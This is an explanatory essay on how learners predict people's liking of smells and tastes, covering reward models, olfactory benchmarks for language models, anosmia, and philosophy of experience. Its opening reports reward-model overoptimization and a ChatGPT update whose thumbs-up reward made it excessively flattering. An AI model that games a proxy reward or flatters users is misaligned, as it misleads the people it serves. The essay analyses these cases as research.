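Training a chatbot against a reward model also means searching for answers with high predicted scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effects of this search in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly, and then scored those answers with the gold model.

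One of their search methods was best-of-*n*, in which a language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. More searching raised the smaller model's score. It also raised the gold score at first, but with enough searching the gold score could level off and then fall.

They found that a simple formula fitted the gold score well. They measured how far the selection had moved the answers from the language model's usual ones by *d*, the square root of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gain in gold score was then about

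*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The first term represents the benefit of searching, and the second represents the growing cost of its errors. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the gain is 0.64 for the best of 4 answers and peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 148. For the best of 22,000, it falls to 0.75. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. Because the gold model was itself a program, the experiment measures how far one learner departs from another, and people's judgments could follow a different curve.

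*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that this problem is inherent to best-of-*n* when *n* is large, and proposes a more cautious method whose results don't get worse as *n* grows. Vizier's policy was the opposite, to seek out recipes with uncertain scores. That made sense for cookies because people would taste each one within a day or so and correct the estimate. A company about to ship a million bottles of perfume should be more cautious and avoid one that might be a mistake.

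### What another tasting can and can't correct

Having new people taste or smell the chosen product corrects the learner's errors about immediate liking. If the company in the first example had 50 new people smell perfume C, their average rating would probably be close to 60. Tasters would notice the nail polish flavor of an overdosed beer in one sip. The new ratings must be collected after the choice, because the ratings that led to a candidate being chosen are likely to be too high.

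But more tasting can't correct for something the tasters aren't rating, and health is the clearest case. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, imagine a company that wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of testers still like. Calories matter there because the company wrote them into the goal. Google's tasters rated only how good the cookies were, so the lower sugar in the California recipe reflects their taste and possibly the baking, and the search could just as easily have raised the sugar. Schreurs and colleagues encourage brewers to use their results for drinks with less alcohol, and strongly discourage using the technology to make harmful substances more appealing or addictive.

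Tasters may also tire of a flavor after the test is over. The improved beers tasted sweeter and fuller, which could help them in a side-by-side comparison but make them less pleasant by the third glass. Google's Pittsburgh tasters ate about 13 half-cookies each per session, so their scores may reflect some fatigue within an afternoon, but not whether they would want the same cookie every week. Nobody asked them later that day whether they were glad to have eaten that much.

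A company could send products home with people and ask again after a month how much they like them. That would catch some boredom and regret, but it would slow the feedback loop that made the cookie experiment work. At a month per recipe, 144 recipes would take 12 years, or one year in batches of 12. That delay gives companies a strong incentive to optimize for how much people like the first bite.

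OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT in April 2025, when it released an update that made the chatbot excessively flattering and withdrew it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Before the release, a small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update because the users' response was good.

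## Language models and people who know smell only from words

The learners described so far trained on people's judgments of particular samples. A general-purpose language model learns mostly from ordinary text, in which people praise coffee, complain about drains and review perfumes. It can learn a good deal about smell this way without any contact with an odorant.

In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, Makri and colleagues put 1,010 questions to language models without web access. They tested 21 configurations, each a model with a set amount of reasoning before it answers. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 64.4% across eight tasks.

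| Task | Guessing | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a molecule has a smell | 50% | 92.0% |
| Pick the food or material that a list of molecules comes from | 25% | 80.0% |
| Pick a molecule's main odor descriptor from four | 25% | 77.7% |
| Pick the stronger-smelling of two molecules | 50% | 74.9% |
| Pick the more pleasant of two molecules | 50% | 74.3% |
| Pick the human smell receptors that a molecule activates | varies | 51.1% |
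| Pick every descriptor that applies, from a list of 138 | very low | 38.9% |
| Say how similar two mixtures smell, on a four-step scale | 25% | 26.0% |

The receptor task and the 138-descriptor task use a score that penalizes both missing and extra answers. For example, the reference labels for 2,3-dimethylpentanal are "ethereal" and "green". GPT-5 Pro listed eight descriptors, and only "green" matched. The score is twice the number of matches divided by the total length of both lists, so GPT-5 Pro got 2/10, or 20%. Some of its other answers, such as "fruity", might have seemed reasonable to a person smelling the compound.

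The 64.4% is therefore an average of some nearly solved tasks and one on which the model did no better than guessing. The 80% for foods also reflects knowledge of chemistry more than knowledge of smell, since the model has to identify a food such as chocolate from a list of up to 88 molecules.

The models failed on mixtures because they mostly counted shared molecules. They judged similar pairs correctly about 85% of the time when the mixtures shared many molecules, and almost never when they shared few. But 9 of the 25 most similar pairs shared none. Text probably contains enough information to do better, since descriptor-based features predicted mixture similarity fairly well in the second DREAM contest. A model could describe each molecule, average the descriptions within each mixture and compare the averages.

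These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well score higher. Longer reasoning alone is unlikely to raise scores much, because it added at most about two points to any model's score.

### Names and structural notation

Makri's team asked every question in two formats, one with the compound's name, such as ethyl hexanoate, and one with a string of characters that encodes its structure, in this case CCCCCC(=O)OCC. All 21 configurations did better with names, by about 7 points on average. The gap was 2.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, whose score fell from 52.7% with names to 33.8% with structures. The team took this as a sign that language models rely mainly on word associations and much less on reasoning about structure.

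The results for the descriptor "spicy" support that reading. It applied to nine of the test molecules, and 11 of the 21 configurations missed all nine. The team traced two successes to the compound's name. In one, the model linked 1,2-dihydroperillaldehyde to the better-known perillaldehyde, and then to a cumin-like spiciness.

But comparing the two formats doesn't fully separate recall from inference. A chemical name also conveys structure, since a chemist can tell from "ethyl hexanoate" that the molecule is an ester and probably fruity. A model given the string can translate it into the name and then recall what people have written about the molecule. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each kept more than 95% of their score when given strings instead of names. This could mean they reason well about structure, or only that they read the notation well.

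Part of the gap may come from copying errors that have nothing to do with smell. When molecules were given as strings, the models were much less accurate at choosing the more pleasant or stronger one, yet their numerical ratings of the same molecules correlated with people's about as well as before. A choice was marked correct only if the model copied out the right string, while the ratings required only two numbers.

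Molecules whose smell nobody has described in writing, such as the new odorants Lee's team bought for their panel, would make a better test. A model could still reason from similar molecules, but it couldn't have memorized the answer.

### The more pleasant of two molecules

The pleasantness questions use a panel's mean ratings from the first DREAM contest. Each of the 175 pairs has one molecule rated above the median and one rated below it, at least 10 points apart on the 100-point scale. In one pair, the panel rated ethyl hexanoate 79 and 2-hydroxybenzaldehyde 30. All three models whose answers the team printed chose correctly.

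Every configuration scored between 70.3% and 74.9%. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model overall, got 72.0%, slightly more than GPT-5. With 175 questions, chance alone could produce differences of this size. Greater skill at chemistry or reasoning seems to help language models little on these questions.

All 21 model configurations were right about the same 104 pairs and wrong about the same 25. Noise in the panel means can explain only a few of those 25 errors, because dozens of people rated each molecule and the two means in each pair were at least 10 points apart. More likely, the models learned the same reputations for the molecules from similar text, and some of those reputations didn't match what the panel smelled.

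People rated hexan-2-one at 72 for strength and pyrazine at 21, but three leading models chose pyrazine when asked which smells stronger. Several chemical relatives of pyrazine, found in roasted coffee and green peppers, are famous for their strong smell. The models may have chosen pyrazine because of its relatives' reputation.

The best language models' pleasantness ratings correlated with the panel means at about 0.60, compared with 0.71 for the best model in the DREAM contest. The real difference is probably larger, because leaving out pairs of similar molecules makes a high correlation easier to reach. The panel's ratings have also been public since 2016, so the language models may have seen some of them in training. Even so, 0.60 is high for a system that wasn't built to predict smell. The result applies only to the average person, since the questions asked what "humans" would find pleasant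 and gave no information about any individual.

### Free descriptions and maps made from words

*Grounding olfactory perception in language* (Mascart, Tran and colleagues, 2026) introduces ODIEU, a benchmark that tests whether a model describes a smell as people would, which multiple-choice questions can't do. It draws on three fragrance collections that describe 10,124 molecules. Because the collections overlap, they yield 4,324 pairs of descriptions of the same molecule by different people.

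To compare two descriptions, a network turns each into a list of numbers, and a formula measures how similar the lists are. An ordinary network barely distinguished descriptions of the same molecule from descriptions of two random molecules, because it gave too much weight to content unrelated to smell. After the team retrained it on odor descriptions, two people's descriptions of the same molecule had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.25 for random pairs.

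The team then trained CIRANO, which connects a molecule's structure to GPT-2, an early language model, to write descriptions. On new molecules, its descriptions had a similarity of 0.51 to people's. The paper's summary calls this "comparable to humans", while its results section calls it slightly below human agreement. The score is about four fifths of the way from chance to human agreement. But one person is again a weak standard, and the average of two people's descriptions predicted a third person's slightly better than one person's did, at 0.61.

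CIRANO learned from thousands of odor descriptions matched to structures, so its score doesn't show what ordinary text contains. Llama 3.3 is a fairer test. The team asked it to describe molecules from their structural strings, and it did worse than CIRANO. Giving it more than 50 examples didn't improve its results further.

Mascart and colleagues also argue that sentence structure carries information about smell. People's full descriptions matched each other better than they matched sentences generated from short lists of labels. But cutting a description down to labels also removes words, such as "faintly" or the name of an unusual fruit, and losing those words could account for the whole difference.

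Researchers can also study what language models have learned by asking them how similar two smells are. In *Representations of smells* (2025), Kurfalı, Herman and colleagues compared three generations of models, from programs that give each word one fixed list of numbers to GPT-4o. According to Makri and colleagues, GPT-4o did especially well when the human similarity scores also came from judgments about words. Someone who rates "lemon" and "orange" as similar without smelling anything is using much the same knowledge as the model, so a close match is no evidence that the model could predict what people perceive when they smell something.

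*Odor Maps from the LLM-Derived Similarity Scores* (Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers with human judgments of real samples. GPT-4o-mini rated the similarity of every pair among 160 odor names from 0 to 1. The human data were ratings from 1985, in which more than 100 panelists scored how well each of 146 descriptors fitted each sample. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.33, so the model's scores accounted for about 11% of the variation in the human ones. Among three sizes of another model, Gemma 3, the larger ones came closer to the panel.

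The correlation of 0.33 is hard to judge without a noise ceiling. In Huang and Sun's audit, distances from two groups of people who smelled the same molecules also correlated at only 0.33, although those distances came from different kinds of rating.

Harada's team then mapped 75 essential oils from GPT-4o-mini's answers alone. Rose, jasmine and ylang-ylang landed close together, as did three citrus oils and three woody ones. The team suggests that such maps could meet the need for large-scale human ratings. That seems premature, because perfume guides already group these oils the same way. A more useful test would use a pair of oils that smell alike but appear in different families in the guides.

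### Guessing a scent from someone's description

*Sniff AI* was an early attempt to measure perceptual alignment, its researchers' term for agreement between an AI system's assessments and people's sensory judgments. Forty members of the public sniffed essential oils and extracts dispensed by a machine and described them aloud without naming them. An OpenAI model turned each description into a list of numbers, and the system guessed whichever of 20 scents had the most similar list.

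In the first task, people described one scent and the system had three guesses. In the second, people smelled a reference scent and a target and described the difference. The system added the description's numbers to those of the reference scent, guessed the target and released its guess for the person to smell. It had five guesses. The last two columns of the table give the success rates for random guessing without repeats.

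| Task | Right on first guess | Right within the limit | Random, first guess | Random, within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe one scent | 11% | 27.5% | 5% | 15% |
| Compare two scents | 12% | 37.5% | 5% | 25% |

The system did only slightly better than chance in both tasks. Its success rate was higher in the second task largely because that task allowed two extra guesses. People rated the first guess as closer to the target than the reference scent was, but later guesses did not improve on it.

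The system was also biased toward peppermint, which made up 137 of its 648 guesses in the second task, when an even spread would have been about 32. This helped it identify peppermint in seven of eight rounds, but it guessed peppermint for rosemary, eucalyptus and pine too. It never identified rosemary in either task. It identified lemon every time in the first task, but there were only four lemon rounds.

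Some of this weakness came from the design. The system's text for rosemary gave the plant's Latin name and a chemical registry number but did not describe its smell, so a participant's description of it as "very green and fresh" had little to match. A current chatbot that could ask follow-up questions would probably do much better.

The interviews are more relevant to liking. One participant found that calling a scent pleasant confused the system and learned to avoid emotional words. But "pleasant" is a poor clue among 20 essential oils that people mostly enjoy, so the confusion doesn't show that the model lacked information about which smells are pleasant. Other participants complained that the system missed references to their own experience, such as a bakery and coffee shop. It did connect "a teddy bear sleep product" with lavender, an association many people have written about.

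### People born without a sense of smell

Some people also have to learn about smell without smelling anything. *Human olfactory dysfunction* estimates that one or two people in 10,000 are born without a working sense of smell, a condition called congenital anosmia. On average, they or their parents notice the first signs when they are about ten, and a diagnosis takes another 13 years. Children can evidently take part in conversations about smell for years before anyone realizes they can't smell.

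Kartik Chandra, a cognitive scientist at MIT, was one of those children. In *Scent, Sentence, Sentience*, Chandra (2026) recalls a school lesson in which his classmates could taste that a yellow jelly bean was not lemon. His own tasted sweet and slightly sour, like every other jelly bean, so he copied a friend's answers. He hid the condition until adulthood, and says this was easy because he could usually tell from the situation whether to look delighted or disgusted.

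He worked out how smell behaves from what people did and said. He inferred that smells weaken with distance because people bring things to their noses, that they travel around corners because people notice cookies baking in another room, and that they linger because people can smell wine on his breath after he has swallowed it. He can also cook for friends, substitute one spice for another and say that a fault "reeks" of a bug in the code.

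He mostly errs by assuming that things have no smell until someone tells him otherwise. He was 23 when he learned that people can smell metal. People rarely mention the smell of coins or door handles, so he had little chance to find out.

This is one man's account of himself, and his friends may be too polite to criticize his cooking. Small group studies suggest the same thing, however. Giraudet, Mattioni and Lettieri asked people with congenital anosmia and matched controls to sort, rate and list properties of words connected with smell. The two groups were alike in important respects but differed in how they thought about the value of these words. In preliminary results from *Does an Impaired Sense of Smell Make it Harder to Think About Things like Garlic?*, people with anosmia verified facts about smelly things as well as controls did. But such questions are easy, and someone who lost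 their sense of smell later in life could answer them from memory.

People can use the same word fluently without noticing that they mean different things by it. *Anosmia and Taste* reports that people born without smell often insist that their sense of taste is the same as everyone else's. They are right about what the tongue detects but not about flavor, and an ordinary conversation about dinner may never reveal the difference. In *Learning about the Functions of the Olfactory System*, Croy, Negoias and colleagues (2012) found that 32 people with congenital anosmia differed only slightly from 36 controls in smell-related daily life. The differences included more social insecurity among the people with anosmia.

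Chandra is confident in his understanding of smell except when it comes to enjoyment, and writes that "my theory of smell stops at pleasure". He can learn which smells people like because they often talk about it, but they seldom explain what makes a smell pleasant, and he has no favorites of his own. Knowing which smells people like is enough to choose which of two molecules smells nicer, and the benchmark suggests that text supplies a fair amount of that knowledge.

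### People born blind and what they know of color

Researchers have studied the same question about color for longer. In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, Marmor (1978) gave people pairs of color names and asked how similar the colors were. The judgments of people blind from early life produced an arrangement much like the color wheel, with neighboring hues such as red and orange close together. These people had learned how colors relate without seeing any, so they partly resemble the color scientist imagined by the philosopher Frank Jackson.

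Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults*, tested whether blind people learn what animals look like by remembering what sighted people tell them, for example that elephants are gray. If so, they should do best on features that are easy to put into words. The researchers asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and color. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about everything except color, although color was the easiest feature for sighted people to describe.

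Blind participants' errors suggested that they were inferring an animal's appearance from its kind and where it lived. For example, a bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, and it flies, so it is probably shaped like a bird. This reasoning works for texture and shape, which tend to correlate with an animal's way of life, but much less well for color.

The language models' mistake about pyrazine looks similar. Inferring a compound's smell from its chemical family works for sulfur compounds, which usually smell bad, but fails when a small change in structure transforms the smell. In both cases, the learner does well only where the hidden feature follows from the category.

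Even grammar contains clues to what words for perception mean. Chandra retells a study by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman of Kelli, a girl born blind. As a small child, she helped play a trick in which her mother searched for a jack-in-the-box that they had shut. Asked about it, Kelli said her mother had looked but not seen. English speakers say "Look!" as a command and "Do you see?" as a question, and rarely the reverse, because people can choose to look but can't choose to see. Landau and Gleitman argued that a child could learn the difference from such patterns. Chandra thinks he may have learned the difference between sniffing and smelling in the same way.

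### Why text contains so much about smell

People write about the world they perceive, so patterns in their writing partly follow patterns in perception. A simple way for a program to use this is to count which words occur near each other. Here are some invented counts.

| | near "fresh" | near "squeeze" | near "saddle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| lime | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| leather | 0 | 1 | 5 |

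One common measure of similarity multiplies the matching counts, adds up the products and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. For lemon and lime, the similarity is (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. For lemon and leather, it is 3 / (5 × 5.1), or 0.12. The program correctly puts lemon closer to lime, although "squeeze" and "saddle" have nothing to do with smell. The same method would put vanilla close to chocolate because both are ice cream flavors, although they don't smell much alike.

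In *Predicting natural language descriptions of mono-molecular odorants*, Gutiérrez, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018) used such word similarities from text to extend predictions from a small set of general descriptors, on which odorants had been rated, to many others, with an accuracy above 0.5 for up to 70 descriptors. For example, if people rate an odorant as fruity and sweet, "strawberry" is more likely to apply than "tar".

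Language models can recover similar structure for other senses. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to judge how similar stimuli were. From the answers, they recovered the color wheel and the spiral that represents musical pitch. They describe the results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, since a better model might extract more. Their tests didn't include smell. The models received colors as numerical codes rather than names, so they may have worked partly from the numbers, much as a model can work from a molecule's structural string.

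Like Qian's animal data, a test with mice suggests that odor descriptions reflect more than habits of speech. Mascart's team recorded activity in the mouse olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. They fitted a simple map from the recordings to human descriptions, leaving out one odorant at a time, and used it to generate a description of the missing one. The generated descriptions had a similarity of 0.43 to people's, well above the 0.25 for random pairs, although the test covered only 59 odorants.

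### What nobody wrote down

Text is least informative about things people don't mention, sometimes because they are obvious. Chandra points out that "black sheep" is a more common phrase than "white sheep", so a program that only counted words could conclude that sheep are usually black. Chatbots no longer make that mistake, but it is harder to correct for facts that almost nobody states, such as which everyday objects have a faint smell.

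Other smells have no name. English speakers mostly name smells by their source, so they have little to write about a smell whose source they can't identify. Other languages may fill some of the gaps. Makri and colleagues translated the 138-descriptor task into 21 languages and combined one model's answers across all of them. The combined answers ranked descriptors that applied above ones that didn't about 83% of the time, compared with 78% for the best single group of related languages. The team suggests that different languages contribute different knowledge, but averaging 21 answers would reduce random error even if all of them were in English. Because the descriptors were translated from English, the test also left out smell words that English lacks, such as those in Jahai.

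Rare molecules are a larger gap, because nobody has written about the smell of most of the likely odorants that Lee's team listed. A language model has to infer their smells from related molecules, and Sell's triplets show that such inferences can be badly wrong.

Personal reactions may be the hardest to recover from text. People have written millions of opinions about lavender, but a particular customer may never have written hers down. A model trained on those opinions can predict that she will probably like lavender soap, but it can't infer that the smell reminds her of a hospital unless she, or someone who knows her, mentions it.

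## Does a predictor need to have the experience?

If a customer says that lavender reminds her of a hospital, a learner that has never smelled lavender or disliked a hospital can predict that she won't buy lavender soap. Several philosophers have argued that anyone in that position is missing something, but whether this makes their predictions worse is a separate question.

### Three arguments that something is missing

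In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) asks whether people can understand the experience of an animal that finds its way by sonar.

1. If an animal is conscious, there is something it is like to be that animal.
2. To grasp what that is, someone has to take up the animal's point of view, at least roughly.
3. People do this by imagination, which works with material from their own experience.
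4. Bat sonar is unlike any human sense, so people can form only a sketchy idea of what it is like.

A man who imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in his mouth learns only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat.

Nagel sees an obstacle to understanding a bat's experience but no comparable obstacle to studying its brain, so a scientist might predict exactly when a bat will turn toward a moth without knowing what using sonar is like for the bat. He also treats the obstacle to understanding as a matter of degree, since people only partly understand one another's experience.

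Nagel ends by proposing an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences to beings that can't have them. He suspects that structural features of perception would be the easiest to describe this way. The principal odor map is a modest example, because its distances show that jasmine smells more like lavender than like garlic. Someone who had never smelled anything could learn every distance on the map and still not know what jasmine smells like, a limit Nagel calls a "blank wall".

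In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), Frank Jackson imagines Mary, a scientist who has learned everything physical about color vision from inside a black-and-white room. When she leaves the room and sees color, she seems to learn something. If she does, there was a fact that all her physical information left out, so physical information can't be all there is. Jackson applies the same reasoning to tasting a lemon or smelling a rose.

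Mary's ignorance doesn't stop her from predicting what people say about color, because she already knows how light from the sky affects the eye, the brain and finally the vocal cords of someone who says "The sky is blue". Jackson also defends the view that the felt qualities Mary learns about have no effect on the physical world. He compares their apparent effects to a film in which a fist seems to knock a man's head back, although the projector produces both images. A mark of 79 on a pleasantness scale is a physical event, so if Jackson is right, knowing how the rose smells could not help Mary predict it, given everything else she knows.

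Real learners have nothing like Mary's complete information, so experience could still be a useful shortcut for them. Jackson later changed his mind, writing in *Postscript on Qualia* that enough physical information would, in principle, reveal the redness of what people see.

The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about choice. The main example in her article *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), a companion to her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, is the decision to have a child.

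1. To choose rationally, a person estimates how good each outcome would be and how likely it is.
2. People deciding whether to have a child mostly consider what being a parent would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what that is like before having a child.
4. They therefore can't estimate its value, even roughly, and a choice based on such an estimate isn't rational.

Paul makes the same point about food. In her example, recounted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people who have only heard that durian "smells like dead rats" don't know what it is like to taste it or how they will value the experience.

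Paul's conclusion is about how the person who will have an experience values it. In a footnote, she allows that someone with complete scientific knowledge might predict which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause. She also considers people who decide whether to have a child by looking at how parents' lives usually turn out. She thinks it would be bizarre for a woman who has always wanted a child to remain childless because parents report lower satisfaction on average. She objects partly because the evidence is too coarse to predict how one woman's own life would go. A better predictor could fix that, but the woman would still be setting her own feelings aside.

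*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that new experiences usually resemble familiar ones enough for people to estimate their value. This seems right for most smells. In the earlier example of a divisive musk, a customer's ratings of ten related smells reduced the typical error in predicting how much she would like it from 30 points to 23. That is accurate enough to help her decide whether to buy a sample, though she still wouldn't know how the musk smells.

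### Abilities instead of facts

Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, agrees that people can't know what Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, tastes like until they taste it. He thinks tasting it gives them the ability to recognize the taste, to imagine it, and to predict their own behavior by imagining it, but doesn't teach them a new fact. Someone who has tasted Vegemite can easily predict whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

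Lewis compares people to a machine with two parts. One part is a data bank that stores information and draws inferences from it. The other makes a template of each pattern it encounters and uses the template to recognize that pattern later. Putting a full description of a new pattern in the data bank doesn't create a template, so the machine has the information but lacks the ability to recognize the pattern.

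In odor research, a language model is like this machine's data bank. An electronic nose is like its template maker, since it can store the sensor pattern of garlic and recognize garlic the next day. Recognition is one of the abilities on Lewis's list, and the nose has it with no sign of any experience, so knowing the smell of garlic can't consist of recognition alone.

Schwarz argues in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that readers often misread Lewis as saying that knowing what an experience is like involves no factual knowledge. The misreading depends on what Lewis means by "information". In the 1983 postscript, his point is that tasting Vegemite doesn't rule out any possibility that was open before. If he is right, experience gives people one way of making predictions, and a learner without the experience needs another.

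Lewis is also a functionalist. He defines a mental state by its causal role, which is what typically causes it and what it causes in turn. People's judgments about a smell are part of that role. If a learner could match every judgment people would make about a rose, in every situation, a functionalist could say that it had nothing more to learn about how roses smell to them. Nagel rejects this approach because he thinks a robot could have all the same functional states and feel nothing.

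Even for a functionalist, matching people's judgments isn't the same as liking roses, because people who like the smell also lean in, sniff again and buy rose-scented soap, and a network that outputs a rating of 79 doesn't do these things.

### Simulating people or applying a theory

Two main accounts describe how people predict one another. According to simulation theory, people imagine themselves in someone else's place, notice their own response, and assume the other person would respond similarly. According to the rival account, often called theory-theory, people apply general knowledge of how minds work. A host who wonders whether a guest will enjoy durian could sniff the fruit and notice her own reaction, or she could reason that people who grew up with durian usually like it and many others don't. Most people probably do some of both.

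The results on odor suggest that a learner can predict what people like without simulation, which would require responses of its own. The best DREAM model's predictions from chemical structure correlated with average pleasantness ratings at 0.71, and people born without a sense of smell can learn which smells others enjoy. A learner without responses has to rely on a theory in a broad sense, which may be thousands of fitted weights rather than rules anyone could state.

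Simulation has an advantage in unfamiliar cases. A person can sniff a new molecule and react within seconds, even if its structure would mislead a model. She doesn't need a theory of hunger to notice that pizza smells less appealing after lunch. But her reaction depends partly on her own taste, which gives her no information about someone else's.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the true panel means of different smells have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each person's stable taste varies around those means with a standard deviation of 20 points as well. Two people's likings then correlate at 0.5, if we ignore inconsistency in each person's own ratings. The table gives the typical error in predicting how much a stranger likes a particular smell.

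| Prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The same overall average for every smell | 28 |
| The predictor's own liking, taken at face value | 28 |
| The predictor's own liking, moved halfway to the overall average | 24 |
| The true panel mean for that smell | 20 |

Someone who assumes that a stranger shares her liking predicts the stranger's ratings no better than someone who guesses the same number for everything. Her own reaction becomes useful once she gives it less weight, because she is human and her liking is a sample of human liking. One other person's rating would be just as useful. A learner with no reactions of its own can do better still if it has enough ratings to estimate the panel mean.

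### Asking someone who has already been there

Simulation should have an advantage when people predict their own enjoyment, since they imagine the experience with the right tastes. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested this in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). In their first experiment, undergraduate women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. According to *Time*, each woman received either the man's photograph and profile or another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed her date with him.

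The women who knew only the other woman's rating made more accurate predictions. The researchers report 25 women and Time reports 33. The other eight may have supplied ratings without making predictions. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, and they too did better when they knew only how another student had reacted. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* reports that asking someone else makes people 30 to 60 percent more likely to predict their own experience accurately. Both the participants and independent judges had expected information about the event itself to work better.

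Another woman's rating helps because women partly agree on which dates they enjoy. A woman looking at a man's photograph can draw on her own tastes, but she has to guess what he is like in conversation. If two women's enjoyment of the same dates correlates at 0.5, the other woman's rating is the better predictor when her own guesses correlate with her later enjoyment at less than 0.5.

The advantage therefore depends on how much people agree and how good the preview is. A photograph and a profile are a poor preview of a conversation, but a perfume tester is a much better preview of a perfume, so a shopper who can sniff one has little reason to rely on a stranger's rating. A single stranger's rating would also be less informative for smells that people disagree about.

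These experiments show that reports can predict better than simulation, which is encouraging for learners that have only reports. But someone still had to go on the date and report on it, and she was a fellow undergraduate. Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) calls her "a total stranger", but the researchers describe her as a neighbor in the same social network. A rating from someone much older, or from a machine that had watched the date, might have been far less useful. A learner trained on a panel's ratings has many such reports, but it depends just as heavily on people who have smelled the samples.

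An experience can also change the person who reports on it. In her 2014 talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. All her friends and family have already become vampires and say it's wonderful. They could be right that she would enjoy it, but the change may have altered what they care about, so she can't tell from their enthusiasm whether it would be good by her present standards. A five-minute date or a sniff of perfume is unlikely to change anyone that much.

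### Does alignment need consciousness?

A learner that predicts people's preferences well might still not act on them. Futurism reports that Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, argued in a Wall Street Journal essay that evolution gave people consciousness as part of what makes them empathetic and social, and that "without it, we would necessarily be sociopaths". He concluded that chatbots need consciousness to share human values.

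*The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) sets out what Graziano means by consciousness. It proposes that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, much as it uses a model of the body to control movement. The model leads the brain to conclude that it has subjective experience. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that people can better predict what others will do if they use the same kind of model for other people's attention.

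On this theory, engineers could build the relevant mechanism. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) gave artificial agents a model of attention and trained them in groups. In preliminary results, agents that used the model as an internal control performed best. This is some evidence that modeling attention helps agents coordinate, but not that it makes them considerate, since a better model of other people's attention would also help someone steal from them.

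Graziano's comparison with sociopaths has a similar weakness. Human sociopaths are presumably conscious, so consciousness isn't enough to make someone care about other people. Some may also be good at working out what others want, which suggests that someone can predict a preference without caring about it.

In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie draws a related distinction between cognitive empathy, which is reasoning about another person's state, and an emotional response. The reasoning makes it possible to give the particular help that person needs, and the emotional response supplies the motivation to give it. The point about motivation is the stronger part of the case for Graziano's view, because people's motivation to help does seem to depend heavily on feeling.

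Machines may get their motivation in other ways. A company can use the same network's predictions of pleasantness to choose the nicest scent for a soap or the foulest for a stink bomb. The company decides how to use the predictions, just as chatbot developers decide how to use a reward model's scores. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that feelings may serve useful functions in people without being the only way to serve them. For example, a machine could investigate surprising events without a human-style feeling of curiosity.

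This reply shows that Graziano hasn't established that consciousness is necessary, but it leaves open whether current training methods produce reliable motives. If prediction and motivation are separate, a chatbot's accurate account of what its users value is also no evidence that it will act on those values. A defender of Graziano could point out that every creature known to care about others has feelings, but those creatures all evolved, so they are weak evidence about systems built by other means.

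Some researchers want to give machines something like feelings anyway. *Artificial consciousness* describes work by Asada, who gave a robot a model of the nervous system's response to pain and a mechanism meant to make it respond to others' pain. The same survey covers a proposal by Man and Damasio, in which machines that must keep their own internal state in balance would gain a source of motivation similar to feeling. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* reports on a University of Southern California proposal to give AI a sense of personal vulnerability.

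A machine that minds damage to itself has a reason to protect itself, but it needs something more to mind damage to a person. Asada's second mechanism therefore matters more for ethics than the first. Machines with feelings might also suffer, and the survey mentions a call to suspend research on artificial consciousness until 2050 for that reason. In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), Graziano notes conflicting speculation that consciousness would make AI more cooperative or more likely to harm people, and the view that a conscious AI would deserve moral consideration.

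### A learner with tastes of its own

Giving a learner feelings could also make its predictions worse. A perfumer whose gene variants impair the OR7D4 receptor may find androstenone mild and pleasant, and put more of it in a cologne than most customers can stand. She learns from her own reaction only how the cologne smells to her, just as Nagel's man imagining life as a bat learns only what that life would be like for him.

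Empathy among people can have a similar bias. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues for reasoned compassion rather than empathy, partly because people empathize more easily with those who resemble them.

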